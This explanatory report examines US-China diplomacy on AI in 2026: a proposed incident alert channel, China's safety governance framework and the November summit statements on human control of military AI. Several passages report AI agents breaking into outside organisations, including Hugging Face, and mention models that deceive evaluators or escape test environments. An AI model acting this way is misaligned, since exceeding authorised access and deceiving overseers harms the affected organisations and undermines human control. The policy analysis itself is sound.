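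This reversal is easy to understand. The agents that broke into outside organisations ran on American models, so the danger no longer looked theoretical, and strict rules against it would have mainly affected American companies.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Those controls had dominated the Geneva talks. According to The Indian Express, Bessent named both uncontrollable agents and non-state actors among the threats the two countries needed to discuss.

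Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs. They still agreed to create a regular dialogue and a communication channel for serious incidents. This was a quick change, since in May a researcher at the think tank CSIS had told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

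The White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel or what each side would have to disclose, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Nearly two months later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

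Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal mostly with accidents. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which is almost identical to the route-planning case. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, and thought the channel could cover both.

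Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States is poorly prepared for this, because the federal guidance on control incidents is voluntary and California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese network, the White House might have nothing to tell Beijing unless the company volunteered the information. Even a willing company might not know in time, as OpenAI's delay in July showed.

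### China's framework

The Chinese standards committee has since published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework lists three dangers that come from a model's own conduct or development: models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The committee also asks developers to check safety during training. These points closely match the concerns of American researchers, so the attitude that the Americans reported from Geneva now looks out of date.

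But the framework is non-binding guidance, and Zhao told The Indian Express that it gives independent evaluators no legal right to continuing access during training. China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public. Those companies have some duties over training data, and regulators can inspect their data and algorithms. But a company that only publishes a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. The rules might also not cover an agent being tested inside a laboratory, although most of the incidents of 2026 began in testing.

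The committee also published a guide to using agents securely in July, and in September it began consulting on another about developing them. These guides are not mandatory national standards either. The two governments therefore treat loss of control similarly. Each has recognised the danger in official documents and left most of the precautions to companies, although China has stricter rules for products that reach the public.

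Beijing was less receptive to calls for a slowdown. Amodei had paired his proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. When Reuters asked about this on 14 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that threat narratives and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. Zhao reads this as a response to Amodei's framing. On that reading, it is still unclear what Beijing would think of a slowdown without the chip measures.

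### The November statements on human control

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the new dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the leaders' approaches, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

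On 20 November, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but his wording left the scope unclear. He said that people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second commitment is much narrower and could allow a drone to pick its own target in a small engagement. VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In September, the US defence secretary had announced plans for a new autonomous warfare command.

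The agreement concerns what governments delegate to AI, not agents that exceed their instructions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments set clear limits. That would be close to what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control. Requiring a person to approve an attack would not prevent that loss of control if the person approved whatever the machine suggested.

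In its account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. The governments had kept chips out of the September talks without settling the dispute.

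### Whether shared enemies make agreement easier

The argument in the Brookings–Tsinghua essays is persuasive in principle. Neither the United States nor China wants a terrorist group to make a biological weapon, and both can work to prevent it without limiting their own research. Chan notes that the two countries have already cooperated to a limited degree against terrorism, cybercrime and drug trafficking. Talks about losing control of AI systems seem harder, because the precautions apply to the companies each government hopes will lead in AI.

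The agreements so far do not follow this pattern.

| Date | What the two governments accepted | Which threat it concerns | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophe through misuse or problems of control | Both | Declaration with many other countries |
| November 2024 | People should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Governments' own use of AI | Agreement between the two leaders |
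| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for serious incidents | Potentially both | White House fact sheet, with no published trigger |
| November 2026 | People should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Governments' own use of AI | Bessent's spoken account |

None of these steps is specifically about non-state misuse. The most practical one, the incident channel, came two months after American AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and experts discussed it largely as a way to handle accidents. The two agreements on military decisions concern human control but have little to do with runaway agents.

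One reason may be that misuse is less separate from the rivalry than it sounds. On 20 November, Bessent claimed that all AI-based attacks came from Chinese models, and called American technological leadership the best defence. The claim is wrong, since most of the recorded cases involve American models, but it shows how easily a discussion of criminals can become an argument about which country's companies supplied their tools. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he defended tighter chip restrictions in the same interview.

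Cyberattacks are a particularly awkward subject because Anthropic has attributed one of the best-known AI-assisted campaigns to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. American officials may therefore hesitate to tell Beijing what their companies know about hackers. Sharing prompts and methods, as Chan suggests, could reveal how the companies detect attacks. A warning that an agent has escaped might reveal less, and a government has a strong reason to send one quickly, so that the other side does not mistake an accident for an attack.

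Four agreements in three years are too few to show that autonomous action is the easier subject to agree on. Events also heavily influenced the timing of the 2026 talks, and a terrorist attack using AI might have led to a channel with a different purpose. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who formerly worked at the National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow on any aspect of AI.

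Biological weapons would be a fairer test of the argument about shared enemies than cyberattacks. Neither government would gain from an epidemic that spread across borders, and both could require the same checks on orders for dangerous DNA without giving up an advantage in AI. The reported results of the September and November summits don't include such checks.
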